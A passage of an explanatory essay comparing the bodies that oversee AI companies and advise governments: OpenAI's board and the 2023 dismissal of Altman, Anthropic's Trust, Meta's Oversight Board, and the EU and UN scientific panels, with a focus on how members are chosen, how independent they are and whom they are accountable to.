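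Christiano now sits on this committee too, and like Kolter he attends the company's board meetings without a vote. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, was later a founding trustee of Anthropic's Trust, and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation notes that in his government role he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations. This deals with the most obvious conflict of interest, but the government loses one of its best-qualified people for evaluating any company's models. Few experts are available, so a company's supervisory board and a public evaluator can end up competing for the same person.

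### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board provides the clearest case of a supervisory body overruling a company's management. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying they had lost confidence in him. They had no duty to increase profits and did not need the investors' permission.

Altman returned within five days. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes his return to pressure from Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor), venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable shares. Two of the directors who had fired him resigned, and OpenAI began to build a new board. Adam D'Angelo, who had also voted to fire Altman, stayed and now serves on the safety committee.

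The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff and money. The dismissal may have been a mistake, and pressure from employees is one way to correct a board's bad decisions. But employees who stand to gain from a high share price would probably resist some good decisions too.

Anthropic's investors and customers asked its lawyer, Brian Israel, whether what happened at OpenAI could happen there. He told them it could not. His answer may have reassured investors, but it is less reassuring for anyone who hopes the Trust would act in an emergency. Anthropic's staff also own shares, and a chief executive dismissed by the Trust's directors could appeal to them, as Altman's supporters appealed to OpenAI's staff.

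### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It does not test AI models or approve their release, but it is a useful comparison because it has a long public record of overruling the company that created it.

Its founding charter, from 2019, sets out how members are chosen.

1. Meta (then called Facebook) picked the co-chairs.
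2. The co-chairs and the company together picked the other founding members.
3. Since then, a committee of the Board has picked new candidates, whom the company and the public may also suggest.
4. The trustees of a separate trust, which Meta set up and paid for, formally appoint them.

Members can serve up to three terms of three years each. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the Board's code of conduct, but not for a decision about content. Meta put $130 million into the trust at the start and in 2022 promised another $150 million. It cannot take the money back after an unwelcome ruling, although it can refuse to provide more when the money runs out.

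Meta has to follow the Board's verdict on an individual post unless doing so could break the law. In its first five rulings, in January 2021, the Board overturned the company's decision four times. The Board's recommendations about wider policy are not binding. In 2023, for example, the Board ordered Meta to take down a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts, saying a suspension would not fit its policies.

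Meta's Oversight Board has affected how the company treats AI-generated content. In a 2024 case about an altered video of President Biden, the Board criticised Meta's rule on manipulated media as incoherent and recommended labels. Meta then agreed to label more AI-generated material. But when Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, the Board could only criticise the company afterwards for acting hastily.

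### Two panels that advise governments

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, whom the European Commission selects for two-year terms. The Commission planned for up to 60 members. They must have expertise in AI and be independent of the companies that provide it.

The panel's main power is to send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the largest models. The panel can do so if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or is powerful enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules. The Commission then decides whether to demand information, evaluate the model, or require the company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also appoint panel members to evaluate the model on its behalf. An expert may therefore warn about a model and later test it, which saves time but may make it harder for the expert to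 conclude that the warning was mistaken.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. Under a General Assembly resolution of August 2025, the secretary-general proposes candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel summarises research in an annual report, which must be relevant to policy but not prescriptive.

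The UN General Assembly approved the panel's first 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American delegation objected that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate, although supporters had designed it to avoid that charge by giving it no authority over governments or companies. Most of the largest AI companies are based in the United States, which rejected the panel at the outset, and the panel can get information from those companies only if they volunteer it.

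### The five bodies compared

| Body | Who made the first choice? | Does it renew itself? | Whom does it represent? | Who can remove or replace members? | Has it overruled the party it supervises? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Trust | Anthropic's board | Yes, after consulting Anthropic | No group of people; it serves the company's stated mission | The other trustees, when a one-year term ends | No publicly known case |
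| OpenAI Foundation's board | OpenAI's founders, though the 2023 crisis led to a new board | Apparently | No group of people; it serves the nonprofit's mission | The other directors, under the usual rules for nonprofits | Yes, in 2023, for five days |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, then Meta with the co-chairs | Mostly; trustees make the formal appointment | Nobody elects it, though users can appeal to it | The trustees, but not because of a ruling | Yes, often, on individual posts |
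| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | No | Nobody; members are independent experts | The Commission, when a two-year term ends | It can only send alerts and advice |
| UN scientific panel | The secretary-general and the General Assembly | No | Nobody, though members must come from many countries | The General Assembly, when a three-year term ends | It can only report |

None of the five bodies has members who were elected by the people affected by AI or chosen from them by lot. By Coyne's standard, they can supply evidence or expert judgement but have little claim to decide on the public's behalf. The UN panel, which has the least power of the five, comes closest to having a public mandate, through governments.

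### Does self-renewal protect independence?

The advantage of letting a body choose its own successors is that the company cannot replace a strict member with a lenient one. If Anthropic's managers appointed trustees every year, a trustee who wanted to stay would have to please them.

Anthropic and Meta chose the first members of the bodies that oversee them, and people tend to choose successors who resemble them. Letting members choose their successors can therefore preserve a company's original preferences for years after it stops making appointments. It also leaves the company other ways to influence members, such as the prospect of a job. Anthropic's trustees are not allowed to own shares in the company, but Cuéllar moved straight from the Trust to a senior job there. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected anything he did as a trustee, but his colleagues now know that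 such a move is possible. A waiting period of a year or two would reduce the temptation.

Altman's return to OpenAI shows a larger gap, which no rule for choosing a board's successors can close. Investors and employees had no vote on the nonprofit's board, but they could put pressure on it by threatening to leave.

Of these bodies, Meta's Oversight Board has overruled its company most often, and its power to renew its own membership probably explains only part of that record. The Board has money set aside in advance, and its members are protected from removal over their rulings. It also helps that binding decisions, such as an order to restore a post, cost Meta almost nothing to obey, while delaying a new model could cost an AI company billions of dollars. The Board's record is therefore weak evidence that a similar body could block a model's release.

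### Does self-renewal remove accountability?

Members of the public cannot vote out Anthropic's trustees, even if they think the trustees are doing a bad job. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the Trust is a "purpose trust", which pursues a goal instead of looking after named beneficiaries. Its goal is the long-term benefit of humanity, which does not give any particular person or group standing to object.

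If thezvi's reading is right, the founders and employees can overrule the trustees. This makes the trustees less independent but does not make them accountable to the people AI might harm.

The OpenAI Foundation also chooses its own members, but the elected attorneys general of California and Delaware can hold it to its promises. They supervise charities in their states, and they obtained commitments from OpenAI before they let it restructure. A body that chooses its own members can therefore still be accountable to the public if an outside authority can enforce its duties. This check is loose because voters choose an attorney general mainly for other reasons, such as crime. Besley and Coate saw the same problem in letting governors appoint utility regulators.

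Publishing decisions also provides accountability, even when no one has the power of dismissal. Meta's Oversight Board explains its rulings in public, so readers can judge its reasoning and see when the company ignores a recommendation. Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee publish much less. Both could disclose each year how often they objected to a decision and how often the company went ahead anyway, without revealing anything about an unreleased model.
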